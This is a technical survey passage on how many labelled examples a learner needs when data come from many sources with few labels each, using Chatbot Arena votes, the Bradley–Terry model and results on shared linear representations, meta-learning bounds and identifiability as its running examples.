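# Learning one model from many sources that each supply few labels: what sample-complexity results allow and forbid

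## The problem: many sources, few labels from each

In many learning problems the data come from many sources, such as people, hospitals or mobile phones, and each source supplies only a few labelled examples. The sources are alike in some ways and different in others, and statisticians and computer scientists have long asked how far having many sources can make up for having few labels from each. On Chatbot Arena, for example, a public website for comparing AI language models, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 243,329 votes from 90,051 users by 21 January 2024, about 2.7 each. By contrast, a dataset it lists from the AI company Anthropic has 338,704 conversations from 143 people, almost 2,400 each.

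The site has grown a great deal, but the number of votes per person has grown much less. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a log that runs to August 2024 and holds 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of 3.7 each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a later total of over 3 million votes. In January 2026, LMArena (2026), the company behind the site, claimed more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month, though a conversation need not end in a vote. Votes are also spread very unevenly. In the part of the log that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, or about 55 to 70 each, compared with two or three for everyone else. The identifiers derive from network addresses, so a whole office may share one and one person may have several.

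### Terms and notation

A source is anything that supplies a batch of labels, such as a voter, a hospital or a task. There are T sources with n labels each, for a total of N = nT labels. The shared part is what all sources have in common, and the source-specific part is what differs between them. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of recognising faces in personal photographs. A shared neural network turns any photograph into a short list of facial features, and a final layer specific to each person turns those features into the names of that person's friends.

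In the simplest mathematical version, an input is a list of d numbers. The shared representation is a k × d matrix B that reduces the list to k numbers, where k is much smaller than d. The source-specific parameter θₜ is a list of k weights that source t applies to the result.

In the Arena, labels are scarce mainly for estimating each voter's own weights. The language model LLaMA 7B represents an answer by 4,096 numbers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of how developers train AI models on human judgments. Suppose that voters' preferences depend on only ten combinations of those numbers, so that d = 4,096 and k = 10. The matrix B then has 40,960 entries, and the votes of January 2024 outnumber them six to one. But the voters have 900,510 weights in total, nearly four times the number of votes. Counting unknowns proves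 nothing by itself, but fewer than three votes from a person give a learner little information about that person's ten weights.

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of labels a learner needs to reach a stated error ε. With many sources, it depends on both the number of sources, T, and the number of labels from each, n, because a thousand labels from one person are different data from one label from each of a thousand people. Some results describe a single method, whereas a minimax rate is the best error that any method can guarantee on the hardest problem in a stated class. Proving a minimax rate requires showing that some method attains it on every problem in the class and that no method can do better on the hardest. For recovering a shared linear representation, there was long a gap between the error that methods were proven to attain and the error proven to be unavoidable.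 *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) closed this gap for linear regression and yes-or-no classification, under conditions on the inputs. Because minimax rates describe the hardest problem in a class, an easier problem in the same class may need far fewer labels.

A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited number of sources, each giving n labels, would determine it. A learner can estimate such a quantity to any accuracy by recruiting enough sources, even if the error falls slowly. Other quantities are not identifiable because different values can produce exactly the same distribution of labels, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Learning these quantities requires a different kind of label, more labels per source, or an added assumption.

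### Four goals

How many labels a learner needs from each source depends on what it must produce. Sometimes that is only the shared part, B. Cai and colleagues mention scientific uses of this kind, such as finding patterns of brain function common to many imaging studies or the hidden risk factors behind the prices of many financial assets. These uses don't require estimating any single θₜ, so labels from every source help estimate B.

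Multi-task learning aims to learn a good predictor for each source in the training data. The other sources can help with B, but θₜ is specific to source t. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that a learner needs about k/ε² labels from each source, even if it already has the right representation. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly a thousand labels per person, while an Arena voter gives fewer than three. Their figure is a worst-case guarantee, with no assumption about how the θₜ are distributed across the population. A learner who knows that most people's weights lie close together can do better by pulling each person's estimate toward the average.

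Meta-learning uses the training sources to learn a shared part that lets the learner quickly fit a new source, such as a person not yet in the data. For linear regression, Cai and colleagues bound the prediction error on a new source with m labels by a term of order k/m plus the squared error in the estimated representation. The new source's labels reduce only the first term. Without a shared representation, the error is of order d/m. In the Arena example d/k is about 410, so a new person would need about 1/400 as many labels, provided that the training sources have already determined the representation to the same accuracy.

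A leaderboard, or an AI model that gives everyone the same answers, has a different goal, which is to serve the population on average with a single output. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) formalizes this goal by assigning each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for each option and averaging u over the population. A learner with this goal need not estimate anyone's θₜ. This would be the least demanding of the four goals if each person gave direct and honest scores, but most raters of AI models give votes instead.

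### From utilities to votes: the Bradley–Terry model

Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for the Arena because it is difficult to hold many people to one grading scale. To connect votes with utilities, they and most others in the field use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference in utility:

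P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

When β is close to 0, people vote almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always choose the option with the higher utility. If β = 4, a person who values both answers equally picks A half the time. The chance of picking A rises to 73% if its utility is higher by 0.25, 88% if it is higher by 0.5, and 98% if it is higher by 1, the largest difference possible. Increasing the difference from 0 to 0.25 therefore adds 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 10.

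Chess Elo ratings use the same curve in different units, with a 400-point gap meaning odds of ten to one. Chen and colleagues found that the average rating of the models in the Arena's battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. A 245-point gap corresponds to an 80% chance of winning, but they calculate that a model drawn from the later battles would score about 78% against one drawn from the earlier battles. The figure is presumably lower because the gaps between individual models vary widely and the curve flattens as gaps grow, so very large gaps add little to the average chance of winning.

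Votes also cannot identify the absolute level of utility in this model. Adding 0.2 to every option's utility leaves the differences, and therefore the probability of every vote, unchanged, so no number of votes can show whether the winning answer was good. For this reason, Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero and measure the rest against it. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons also determine only differences in the scoring rules that developers fit to human judgments.

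This also helps because a rater who is harsh about everything lowers both utilities equally, so the harshness cancels. On pairs of models that never changed, Chen and colleagues found that the share of voters who declared both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among voters who chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so the change in people's standards had hardly affected their comparisons.

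### The simplest case: estimating a mean

Now let T raters give direct scores, n from each, to the answers of one AI model, and let the learner want only the mean score μ over the whole population of raters. Score i from rater t is

yₜᵢ = μ + aₜ + eₜᵢ

where aₜ is the rater's lasting deviation from the population mean and eₜᵢ is the noise in that particular score. Both have mean zero, with variance τ² between raters and σ² within a rater, and all of them are independent.

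Averaging one rater's n scores reduces the noise but leaves the deviation whole, so the rater's average has variance τ² + σ²/n around μ. *A framework to assess the impact of number of trials*, on the measurement of muscle responses to brain stimulation, makes the same split between subjects and trials. Averaging over the T raters then divides everything by T:

variance of the estimated mean = τ²/T + σ²/(nT)

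Since nT = N, the second term depends only on the total number of labels, while the first depends on the number of raters. Substituting T = N/n gives a variance of (nτ² + σ²)/N. This increases with n, so for a fixed total the variance is lowest at n = 1, when each rater supplies one label. With N = 1,000, τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the figures are as follows.

| Labels per rater (n) | Raters (T) | Variance | Standard error |
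|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.104 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.004 | 1.00 |

A second score from the same rater contains the same aₜ, while a score from a new rater contains a new one. With ten scores per rater, the learner would need 2,800 scores to match the top row. The same pattern occurs in medical studies that estimate quantities other than a mean. *Improving the design of epidemiology studies that use biomonitoring for exposure assessment* calculates how many measurements a study needs to detect a given effect of a chemical exposure on birth weight. The study needs 4,955 measurements with one per woman, 6,074 with two and 15,020 with ten.

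Researchers still often have good reason to ask each person for more than one label, because budgets are usually set in money and recruiting a new person costs more than asking the last one again. If recruiting a rater costs c times as much as a label, the variance for a given budget is lowest near n = √(cσ²/τ²) labels per rater. With c = 9 and the variances in the table, that is six labels. The best n depends as much on the ratio of the two variances as on c. *Power Contours*, a paper on sample sizes in psychology and neuroscience, notes that repeated testing brings no benefit when people differ from one another much more than each person varies across tests, but within-person variation was larger in every type of experiment it examined.

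The formula also holds only if the raters' errors are independent. An influence that affects all raters at once, such as a news story or a change to the website, does not average out as more raters are added. Chen and colleagues had well over a million votes, but the standard error of their main trend rose from 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points when they allowed for correlation between votes in the same week.

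### Which goals resemble the mean

Having few labels per source therefore does not in itself prevent learning. The mean can be estimated at n = 1 because each score is an unbiased estimate of μ, and the deviations average out across raters. But the same data can be useless for estimating τ², the extent to which raters disagree. If deviations and noise are both normally distributed, one score per rater determines only the sum τ² + σ². Raters with firm and differing opinions (τ² = 4, σ² = 1) produce the same distribution of scores as raters who largely agree but score erratically (τ² = 1, σ² = 4), so even a million raters would not distinguish the two cases. A second score from each rater makes τ² identifiable, because it equals the covariance between a rater's two scores, which can be estimated to any accuracy with enough raters.

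If the chance of a vote rose linearly with utility, vote totals would track total utility and average utility would behave like the mean, as Gölz and colleagues explain. Under the Bradley–Terry curve, single votes from many people reveal the average chance of winning. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that this average can favour a different option from the one with the higher average utility. A separate predictor for every training source differs from the mean for another reason, because other people's labels do not add up to one person's θₜ. For the shared representation, the answer depends on the kind of label and on what the learner may assume about the inputs.

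Researchers hold four views on how far many sources can make up for few labels from each. The first is that the total number of labels is what matters, because every label helps the learner estimate what the sources share, whichever source it comes from. The second is that each source must supply a minimum number of labels, below which no number of sources is enough. The third, supported by work on sources of unknown reliability, is that more sources may not help if the learner cannot tell the good ones from the bad. The fourth, held by some theorists, is that one judgment per person cannot reveal the average preference, however many people vote.

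## The view that the total number of labels is what matters

The argument for pooling labels is that sources can jointly supply the labels needed to learn what they have in common. A learner that fits each source separately has to learn this common part again from each source's labels, but if it fits the sources together, it learns the common part only once, and each source needs to contribute only a fraction of the labels for it. Jonathan Baxter developed this argument in his doctoral thesis at Flinders University in Australia, *Learning Internal Representations* (1994), and in a 1995 conference paper of the same name.

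### Baxter's bounds

Baxter's main example is handwriting. A learner that only has to recognise the digit 1 could use a representation that outputs yes for every image of a 1 and no for everything else. That representation would be perfect for this task but useless for recognising a 2 or a letter. Therefore, no number of labels for a single character can determine a representation that suits all characters.

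In his model, the predictor for source t consists of a representation, which all sources share, followed by an output function that belongs to source t alone. The learner picks each of them from a class of candidates. Baxter measures the size of a class by its capacity, roughly the smallest number of functions that come close to every function in the class. If the representations have capacity R and the output functions have capacity G, the learner is in effect choosing among R × Gᵀ combinations, one representation and T output functions. The chance that any one combination looks much better on the labels than it really is falls exponentially with N, the total number of labels. To guard against all the combinations at once, N has to be proportional to the logarithm of their number, which is ln R + T ln G. Dividing by T gives the number of labels that suffices for each source, up to a constant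 factor:

n = O(a + b/T)

Here a is proportional to ln G and b to ln R. A source on its own would need a + b, so when many sources are combined, b is split across them but each source still needs all of a.

For neural networks, the logarithm of capacity grows roughly with the number of weights. In *Learning Model Bias*, a short paper from the same period, Baxter estimates that learning from T sources together reduces the labels needed from each by a factor of (W₀ + W)/(W₀ + W/T), where W is the number of weights in the shared network and W₀ the number in each source's own network. With 100 sources, 10,000 shared weights and 100 weights per source, the labels needed from each source fall about fiftyfold. If the numbers of weights are swapped, they fall by only 1%, because sharing doesn't reduce the labels needed to fit each source's own weights. The factor always lies between 1 and T.

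Baxter also ran a small experiment in which the inputs were rows of ten pixels with one to four neighbouring pixels switched on. Each source was a yes-or-no function that depended only on how many pixels were on. There are 14 such functions, excluding the two that always give the same answer. He trained networks on between 1 and 21 of these functions, with repeats allowed, and in all three runs the number of labels needed per function fell as the number of functions rose. A network trained on one function with 111 labels learned that function well, but its representation barely separated one active pixel from two. Networks trained on more functions separated all four counts.

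The formula a + b/T is an upper bound: this many labels are enough, but fewer might do. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* therefore calls the fall in the bound only a "strong hint" that learning tasks together saves labels. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Baxter proved a lower bound of the same form for networks whose shared features take only the values 0 and 1. In that case, at least, learning the tasks together does divide b among them, and a is unavoidable.

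Baxter's guarantee for new sources requires much more data. To be confident that the representation will also suit a source outside the training data, the learner needs on the order of b sources and a + b/T labels from each. The total is of order ab, far more than the a + b labels that one source would need on its own. He called this number of sources very large and expected learners to need fewer in practice, since the bound covers the worst possible population of sources. In return, each later source needs only a labels.

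### The exact count for linear classifiers

Aliakbarpour and colleagues gave upper and lower bounds on how the required number of labels grows for the simplest kind of shared representation. In their setting, source t labels an input x "yes" when θₜ · Bx exceeds a threshold, where B is the shared k × d matrix and the threshold may differ between sources.

Their result uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class of classifiers can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, straight lines in a plane can separate three points (not all in a row) in all eight possible ways, but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear classifiers on d numbers, it is d + 1. A class with a high VC dimension can fit many patterns by luck, so a learner needs more labels before a good fit is evidence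 that the classifier will work on new inputs.

Aliakbarpour and colleagues treat all T classifiers as one function, which takes the number of a source together with an input and returns a label. They prove that a learner can reach error ε for every distribution of inputs if and only if N is at least of order V/ε², where V is the VC dimension of this combined class. (If some choice of B and the θₜ makes no errors at all, log(1/ε)/ε replaces 1/ε².) The error here is an average over the sources. They then show that

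V = T(d + 1) when T ≤ k

V is of order dk + kT when T > k

With k sources or fewer, a shared representation does not reduce the number of labels needed. The matrix B has k rows, so each source can have its own row containing all d of its weights, with θₜ selecting row t.

When there are more than k sources, they have to share rows, so the combined class has about p = dk + kT adjustable parameters, and V is of the same order. Each label is the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the entries of B and θₜ. The proof of the upper limit uses a 1968 theorem that M such polynomials in p unknowns can produce at most about (cM/p)ᵖ patterns of signs, where c is a constant. Producing every labeling of M inputs requires 2ᴹ patterns, so M can be at most a constant multiple of p.

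Dividing V/ε² by T gives the labels needed from each source when T is larger than k:

n of order (dk/T + k)/ε²

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and leaving out constants and the factor 1/ε², the numbers are as follows.

| Sources (T) | Share of the representation (dk/T) | Source's own weights (k) | Labels per source | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20,000 |
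| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 1,010,000 |

At T = 10 the number of sources equals k, and the formula for that case gives 1,001 labels per source, the same as for learning each source alone. Increasing the number of sources from 10 to 1,000 cuts the labels per source about fiftyfold, but increasing it from 1,000 to 100,000 only halves them. The total rises fiftyfold over that second increase because each additional source adds ten weights of its own.

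The remaining k is for estimating θₜ, which only source t's own labels can determine. In the Arena example, with 90,051 voters, each voter's share of the labels needed to learn the representation is 0.45 on the same scale, less than a twentieth of what that voter's own weights require. If the goal is a good predictor for every source, pooling thus reduces the labels per source from order d to order k and no further. If the goal is only to learn B, θₜ need not be estimated accurately, and Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that k + 2 labels per source can then be enough if perfect classifiers exist.

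### Learning a new source

Once a learner has B, a new source costs few labels, and two groups of researchers worked out how the error on such a source depends on the pooled total. Both studied linear regression, in which the label is the number θₜ · Bx plus noise. In the method of Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, the learner first chooses B and all the θₜ together to minimise the total squared error on the training sources. It then keeps B fixed and fits only the k weights of the new source to that source's m labels. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the noise variance, the excess squared error on the new source is of order

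dk/(nT) + k/m

The term k/m replaces the d/m for learning alone, as in the bound of Cai and colleagues. The first term, the error in the representation, depends only on nT, the total number of source labels, so a label helps equally whichever source it comes from.

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, prove a bound of order dk²/N + k/m, whose first term is larger by a factor of k than that of Du and colleagues. The two results are closer than this suggests, because the bound with dk holds on average over new sources whose weights favour no direction. Such a source has only about 1/k of its squared weight in the direction the learner has estimated worst, whereas a particular new source might have all of it there. For a fixed new source, Du and colleagues also obtain dk²/(nT), plus a term of order k²/n that does not shrink as T grows, so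 their guarantee then depends on labels per source. The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues has no k²/n term.

Suppose again that d = 1,000 and k = 10, and that the training sources supply a million labels in all. If a new source has 100 labels, they are too few to learn anything useful from alone, since d/m = 10. With the shared representation, the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, in units of the noise variance. But if the new source has 20,000 labels, learning from them alone gives 0.05, while using the shared representation gives about 0.1, almost all of it from error in B. Tripuraneni and colleagues connect this with "negative transfer", the common observation that training on other tasks can make results worse. Their condition for a clear benefit is that N/m, the ratio of training labels to the new source's labels, be much larger than k². New sources with few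 labels meet this condition easily, so they gain the most from pooling.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also give a simple method for finding B. For every label y with input x, the learner computes the d × d matrix y²xxᵀ, averages these matrices over all N labels and takes the k directions in which the average is largest. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the noise has variance 1, the expected value of the average is

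2 × (average of βₜβₜᵀ) + (1 + average of |βₜ|²) × I

where βₜ = Bᵀθₜ is the full list of d weights for source t and I is the identity matrix. The second part is equally large in every direction. The first part adds something only in the k directions that the sources use, so those directions stand out.

This calculation never uses which source a label came from. It works with a constant number of labels per source, too few to estimate any θₜ, provided the total is large enough (of order dk² for well-spread sources, or 100,000 in the example). No other result supports the pooling view so directly. But the calculation depends on the inputs being normally distributed, because the formula for the expected value uses the fourth moments of that distribution.

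### Task diversity

Both bounds also require the training sources to differ enough that their θₜ cover all k directions. If every θₜ lies in the same k − 1 directions, the labels carry no information about the last row of B, as Tripuraneni and colleagues point out. Suppose that one of ten features of an answer is its humour, and that none of the people in the data cares about humour. Their votes, however many they cast, contain no information about which combination of the d numbers measures humour, so the learned representation will fail for a new person who does care about it.

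Task diversity means that the θₜ cover all k directions about equally. Du and colleagues arrange the θₜ as the columns of a k × T matrix and require its largest and smallest singular values to be within a constant factor of each other. Sources whose weights come from a normal distribution with similar spread in all directions satisfy this condition with high probability. The sources need not resemble each other, and identical sources violate the condition whenever k is more than 1.

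A learner needs more labels when its sources make little use of some direction. Let ν be the average squared weight that sources place on the direction they use least, with every θₜ scaled to length 1. Well-spread sources have ν = 1/k, which is 0.1 in the example. Tripuraneni and colleagues' guarantee for their moment method implies a squared error in B of order d/(ν²N). If ν were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the learner would need 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee. Their lower bound grows only as 1/ν, and in a separate term, so the number of extra labels actually needed may be much smaller.

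Earlier theory assumed instead that the sources are a random sample from a population. According to Du and colleagues, Maurer and colleagues (2016) obtained an error of order 1/√T + 1/√m under this assumption, and the first term becomes 1/T where perfect prediction is possible. Neither 1/√T nor 1/T shrinks as n grows, and an example in the 2016 paper shows that this is unavoidable in general. Suppose one person in every T belongs to a type that uses a feature nobody else uses. A random sample of T people misses this type about 37% of the time. The sample then contains no information about the feature, however many labels each person supplies, and the next person has a 1/T chance of needing it. The expected error is therefore of order 1/T. The task diversity assumption removes this term because it rules out samples that miss a feature.

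This limit is a problem mainly for learners with few sources and many labels from each. With three labels from each of a million people, 1/T and 1/(nT) differ only by a factor of three. In that case, the diversity assumption matters more because it rules out a feature that hardly anyone in the data uses.

### The objection that each source still needs d labels

The theorem of Du and colleagues requires n to be well above d. Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues (2021) object in *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization* that with so many labels a learner could solve each task in isolation. The proof needs this condition because the inputs from each source must be representative of that source's population for every possible B at once, which takes about d labels. The theorem is still useful because the new source may have far fewer than d labels, but it is not evidence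 that many sources with few labels each can determine B.

The moment method avoids the condition, but its estimate of B still has some error in cases where the data would determine B exactly, because the matrices y²xxᵀ vary from label to label even if the labels contain no noise. Tripuraneni and colleagues also studied a more conventional approach that adjusts B and the θₜ step by step to reduce the total squared error. Their guarantee for this approach stops improving once T exceeds d, unless each source supplies more labels.

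Finding the best B and the best θₜ together is hard in general, but finding either one is an ordinary least-squares problem if the other is fixed. Thekumparampil and colleagues therefore proposed alternating between the two. Their method starts from a rough estimate of B, which can come from the moment method. It uses this B to reduce each input to k numbers and fits each θₜ to the labels of source t. Then it fixes the θₜ and refits B to the labels of all sources together. Each round reduces the error in B until only the part due to noise remains.

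They compare the methods for constant k and well-spread sources. The table omits most logarithmic factors; σ² is the noise variance and N = nT.

| Method | Error in B | Labels needed per source |
|---|---|---|
| Joint fit (Du and colleagues) | σ√((T + d)/N) | d + log T |
| Step-by-step fit (Tripuraneni and colleagues) | σ√(max(T, d)/N) | log T |
| Moment method (Tripuraneni and colleagues) | (1 + σ²)√(d/N) | constant |
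| Alternating fit (Thekumparampil and colleagues) | σ√(d/N) | (1 + σ²) log T |
| Lower limit for any method | σ√(d/N) | constant |

The alternating method attains the lowest possible error, up to the omitted factors, and the number of labels it needs from each source grows only with log T. Going from a thousand sources to a million doubles log T, while d may be in the thousands. It is odd that the requirement grows with T at all. It probably does because a larger set of sources will include more whose inputs are unrepresentative by chance, and the proof has to cover every source. A second version of the method uses only well-behaved sources in each round, and its requirement does not grow with T if the noise is low enough.

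This answers the objection for small k, but less well for k = 10. The full requirement per source is of order (1 + kσ²)k log T + k² when the sources are well spread and the θₜ have length 1. With 100,000 sources and no noise, that is about 27 labels per source for k = 2 and 215 for k = 10, again ignoring constants. If the noise is as large as the signal, the numbers rise to about 73 and 1,370, and the second is more than d = 1,000. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and they hardly depend on d, so the advantage over separate learning grows with d. But they all far exceed the two or three votes of a typical Arena voter. Of the results so far, only those for the moment method support pooling with a handful of labels per source, and they rely on a special assumption about the inputs. Cai and colleagues have since derived an exact rate for B with a second term, which makes the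 required total larger when each source supplies fewer labels.

### When sources arrive one at a time

All these results assume that the learner has every source from the start, and most also assume the same number of labels from each. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) drops both assumptions. Its learner receives the sources one at a time and keeps a current representation. For each new source, it takes a few labels, fits only the source-specific part and checks the error. If the error is acceptably low, the learner moves on to the next source. Otherwise it collects a larger batch from that source and refits the representation to this batch and the stored batches from earlier sources that failed the check.

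The number of refits depends on a quantity called the task-eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of sources in which each one reveals a fault that none of the earlier ones could have revealed. When this dimension is small, a few sources supply large batches of labels for learning the shared representation, and the others supply only enough to learn their own part. The labels needed for the representation therefore don't have to be split evenly across sources, which helps when a few raters are willing to give many judgments and most are not.

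The check requires the learner to know how noisy each source's labels are, or at least an upper limit on the noise. Otherwise, high error on a new source could mean either that the representation is wrong or that the labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues prove that in linear regression no test can reliably tell a correct representation from a badly wrong one with fewer than about √d labels from the source. Up to a constant factor, that is about 32 labels for d = 1,000 and 64 for the 4,096 numbers of the Arena example. From three labels alone, a person who does not share the representation would look like one who shares it but answers inconsistently.

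## The view that each source must supply a minimum number of labels

The bounds for pooling suggest that a learner can make up for fewer labels per source by finding more sources, but according to a second group of results, this works only if each source supplies a minimum number of labels. Below that minimum, the labels contain no information about the shared part, so adding sources doesn't help. A few lines of algebra prove this in the simplest case.

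### One label from each source

Suppose that each source gives a single yes-or-no label, and that the chance of a yes at input x is g(θ·Bx). The function g is symmetric about one half, meaning that g(−z) = 1 − g(z). The Bradley–Terry curve has this property, with x standing for the difference between the features of two answers. Suppose also that weights θ are as common in the population as weights −θ, and that the choice of x has nothing to do with θ. The chance of a yes from a random source is then

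E[g(θ·Bx)] = E[g(−θ·Bx)] = 1 − E[g(θ·Bx)]

The first step uses the symmetry of the population and the second uses the symmetry of g. A probability that equals one minus itself must be one half, so for every x the two labels are equally likely, whatever B is. A learner therefore can't infer anything about B from any number of such labels.

For example, suppose half of all voters choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time, and the other half choose the shorter one 73% of the time. Voters then split evenly on every pair of answers, as they would if nobody cared about length.

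A second label from each source changes this. Let h(z) = g(z) − ½, and let one source label two inputs, x and x′. If the noise in the two labels is independent, the chance that they agree is

½ + 2E[h(θ·Bx) h(θ·Bx′)]

Near zero, g is almost a straight line with some slope s, so for small values of θ·Bx the chance of agreement is about ½ + 2s²xᵀBᵀΣBx′, where Σ is the covariance matrix of θ. The matrix BᵀΣB contains exactly the k directions that B uses, provided that sources differ in all of them. A learner can work out these directions by measuring how often labels agree for enough pairs of inputs. In the example, two votes from the same person both favour length or both favour brevity 61% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody cared about length.

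This is consistent with the moment method of Tripuraneni and colleagues, which never uses the source of a label, because that method relies on the magnitude of real-valued labels. Those labels tend to be larger in magnitude along directions that affect the sources' labels. If votes are coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, y² is always 1, so the matrices y²xxᵀ that the method averages depend only on the inputs.

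Exact symmetry is probably rare, because most voters presumably prefer correct answers to wrong ones, which makes the average of θ nonzero. If g is nearly straight, the chance of a yes is then about ½ + s(θ̄·Bx), where θ̄ is the average of θ, so single labels show the learner only this one direction out of k. The curvature of g gives weak information about the other directions, because disagreement between people flattens the average curve. Single votes therefore reveal what most people want but little of what they disagree about.

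### When every representation fits the data

Two labels are enough in this calculation because the inputs don't depend on θ. That assumption fails on Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and a programmer's votes may be mostly about code. The results of Aliakbarpour and colleagues hold without this assumption, for any distribution of inputs, even one that differs from source to source. The minimum for learning B is then k + 2 labels per source.

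Each source in the model has k weights and a threshold, so k + 1 private numbers. If k = 1, the representation places every input on a line, and the source cuts the line in two. Some cut fits any labels on two distinct points, but no cut fits three points labelled yes, no, yes in that order. If k = 2, the inputs lie in a plane and the source divides it with a straight line. Some line fits any labels on three points that are not on one line, but no line fits the four corners of a square when opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different ones.

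However k + 1 points in k dimensions are labeled, some classifier fits them, unless the points are in a degenerate arrangement. So with k + 1 labels from each source, every candidate for B, right or wrong, fits every source perfectly. Aliakbarpour and colleagues note that further assumptions, such as a wide gap between the yes and no inputs, could make such small samples informative. With k + 2 labels per source, a wrong B can leave a source's points in an arrangement that no θ and threshold fit. This never happens with the true B if the labels contain no errors.

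A non-realizability certificate is a group of labelled points that no classifier in a class can fit. It proves that the representation is wrong for that source, whatever the source's other labels are. Kirchberger proved in 1903 that if no flat boundary in k dimensions separates the yes points from the no points, the same is true of some group of at most k + 2 of those points. So when a representation fails to fit, a certificate of at most k + 2 points is always enough to show it.

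The method of Aliakbarpour and colleagues counts, for each candidate representation B, the sources whose k + 2 labels no classifier on top of B can fit, and chooses the B with the lowest count. This works even though k + 2 labels are far too few to measure how well a representation suits any one source. The proof considers a much larger sample from a source, of order (k/ε) ln(1/ε) labels. If even the best classifier on top of B has error ε, then at least half the time no such classifier fits the whole large sample, which must then contain a certificate. The k + 2 labels the learner has are like a random draw from this sample, and with some small probability they are the certificate. Given enough sources, the learner will find certificates against every bad candidate.

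Because this probability is so small, the required number of sources is very large. It is of order

dk² × (ln(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2)

For k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the second factor is about 23 to the fourth power, or 281,000. With d = 1,000, the formula gives 1.1 billion sources with four labels each. For k = 10, it gives about 2 × 10²¹ sources. These figures leave out a constant that the formula also raises to the power k + 2. With its constants included, the proof guarantees only a one in 47 trillion chance that four labels expose a representation with 10% error. The true chance is probably much higher, because the proof counts only one certificate in each large sample and there may be many.

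### The effect of noise

The method also assumes noiseless labels. With noisy labels, even the true B leaves some sources that no classifier fits, and the candidate with the lowest count may not be a good one. For this case, Aliakbarpour and colleagues use a different method, which uses enough labels from each source to measure how well every candidate works there. It needs on the order of (k + ln(1/ε))/ε² labels per source. For ε = 0.1, that is about 430 labels for k = 2 and 1,230 for k = 10. With that many labels, a learner that knew B could also estimate each source's own weights reasonably well.

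The table compares their guarantees for d = 1,000, k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The numbers leave out constants, so they are useful only for comparison.

| Setting | Labels per source | Sources | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, fewest labels per source | 4 | 1.1 billion | 4.5 billion |
| No noise, more labels per source | 46 | 2.1 million | 98 million |
| Noise allowed, learner outputs one B | 430 | 200 million | 85 billion |
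| Noise allowed, learner refits for each new source | 460 | 1,000 | 460,000 |

Without noise, increasing the labels per source from the minimum of 4 to 46 reduces the number of sources needed about 500-fold and the total number of labels about 46-fold.

The learner in the last row outputs no fixed representation. It stores all the training data and, when a new source arrives with about 460 labels, refits on all the data together. Aliakbarpour and colleagues leave open whether a learner that outputs a single B could succeed with as few sources, so the very large numbers in the other rows may reflect the method of proof as much as the difficulty of the problem. Their paper also does not prove that noise makes hundreds of labels per source necessary. In the calculation with two labels per source, B was identifiable despite noisy labels, but that learner could rely on assumptions about the inputs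 and the population.

Two labels per source are also enough, without assumptions about the inputs, if less is private to each source. Suppose all raters share one rule for scoring answers and differ only in the minimum score they require to approve an answer. That minimum is then each rater's only private number. If a rater approves one answer and rejects another that a candidate rule scores higher, the candidate rule must be wrong, again assuming no noise.

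Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that if even the best threshold for a rater gets a fraction e of the answers wrong, two random labels from that rater are in the wrong order with probability at least e². An error of 10% therefore shows up in at least 1% of pairs. The number of raters needed is on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε², which is about 230,000 for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. Raters who differ only in strictness are thus much easier to learn from than raters who weigh several features differently.

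### Private ideal points

Sources can also have many more private numbers than this. In the ideal-point model, which Coombs introduced in 1950, each person has an ideal combination of the d features and prefers whichever item is closer to it. The ideal point is the person's private parameter θ, and the squared distance from an item x is

(x − θ)ᵀM(x − θ)

The d × d matrix M determines how much each feature counts and how features interact. Most earlier work used ordinary distance, in which every feature counts equally and separately. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, estimated M and θ together from one person's choices. Their example is a shopper who wants one material in a $50 shoe and another in a $200 shoe. Ordinary distance cannot represent a preference for material that depends on price.

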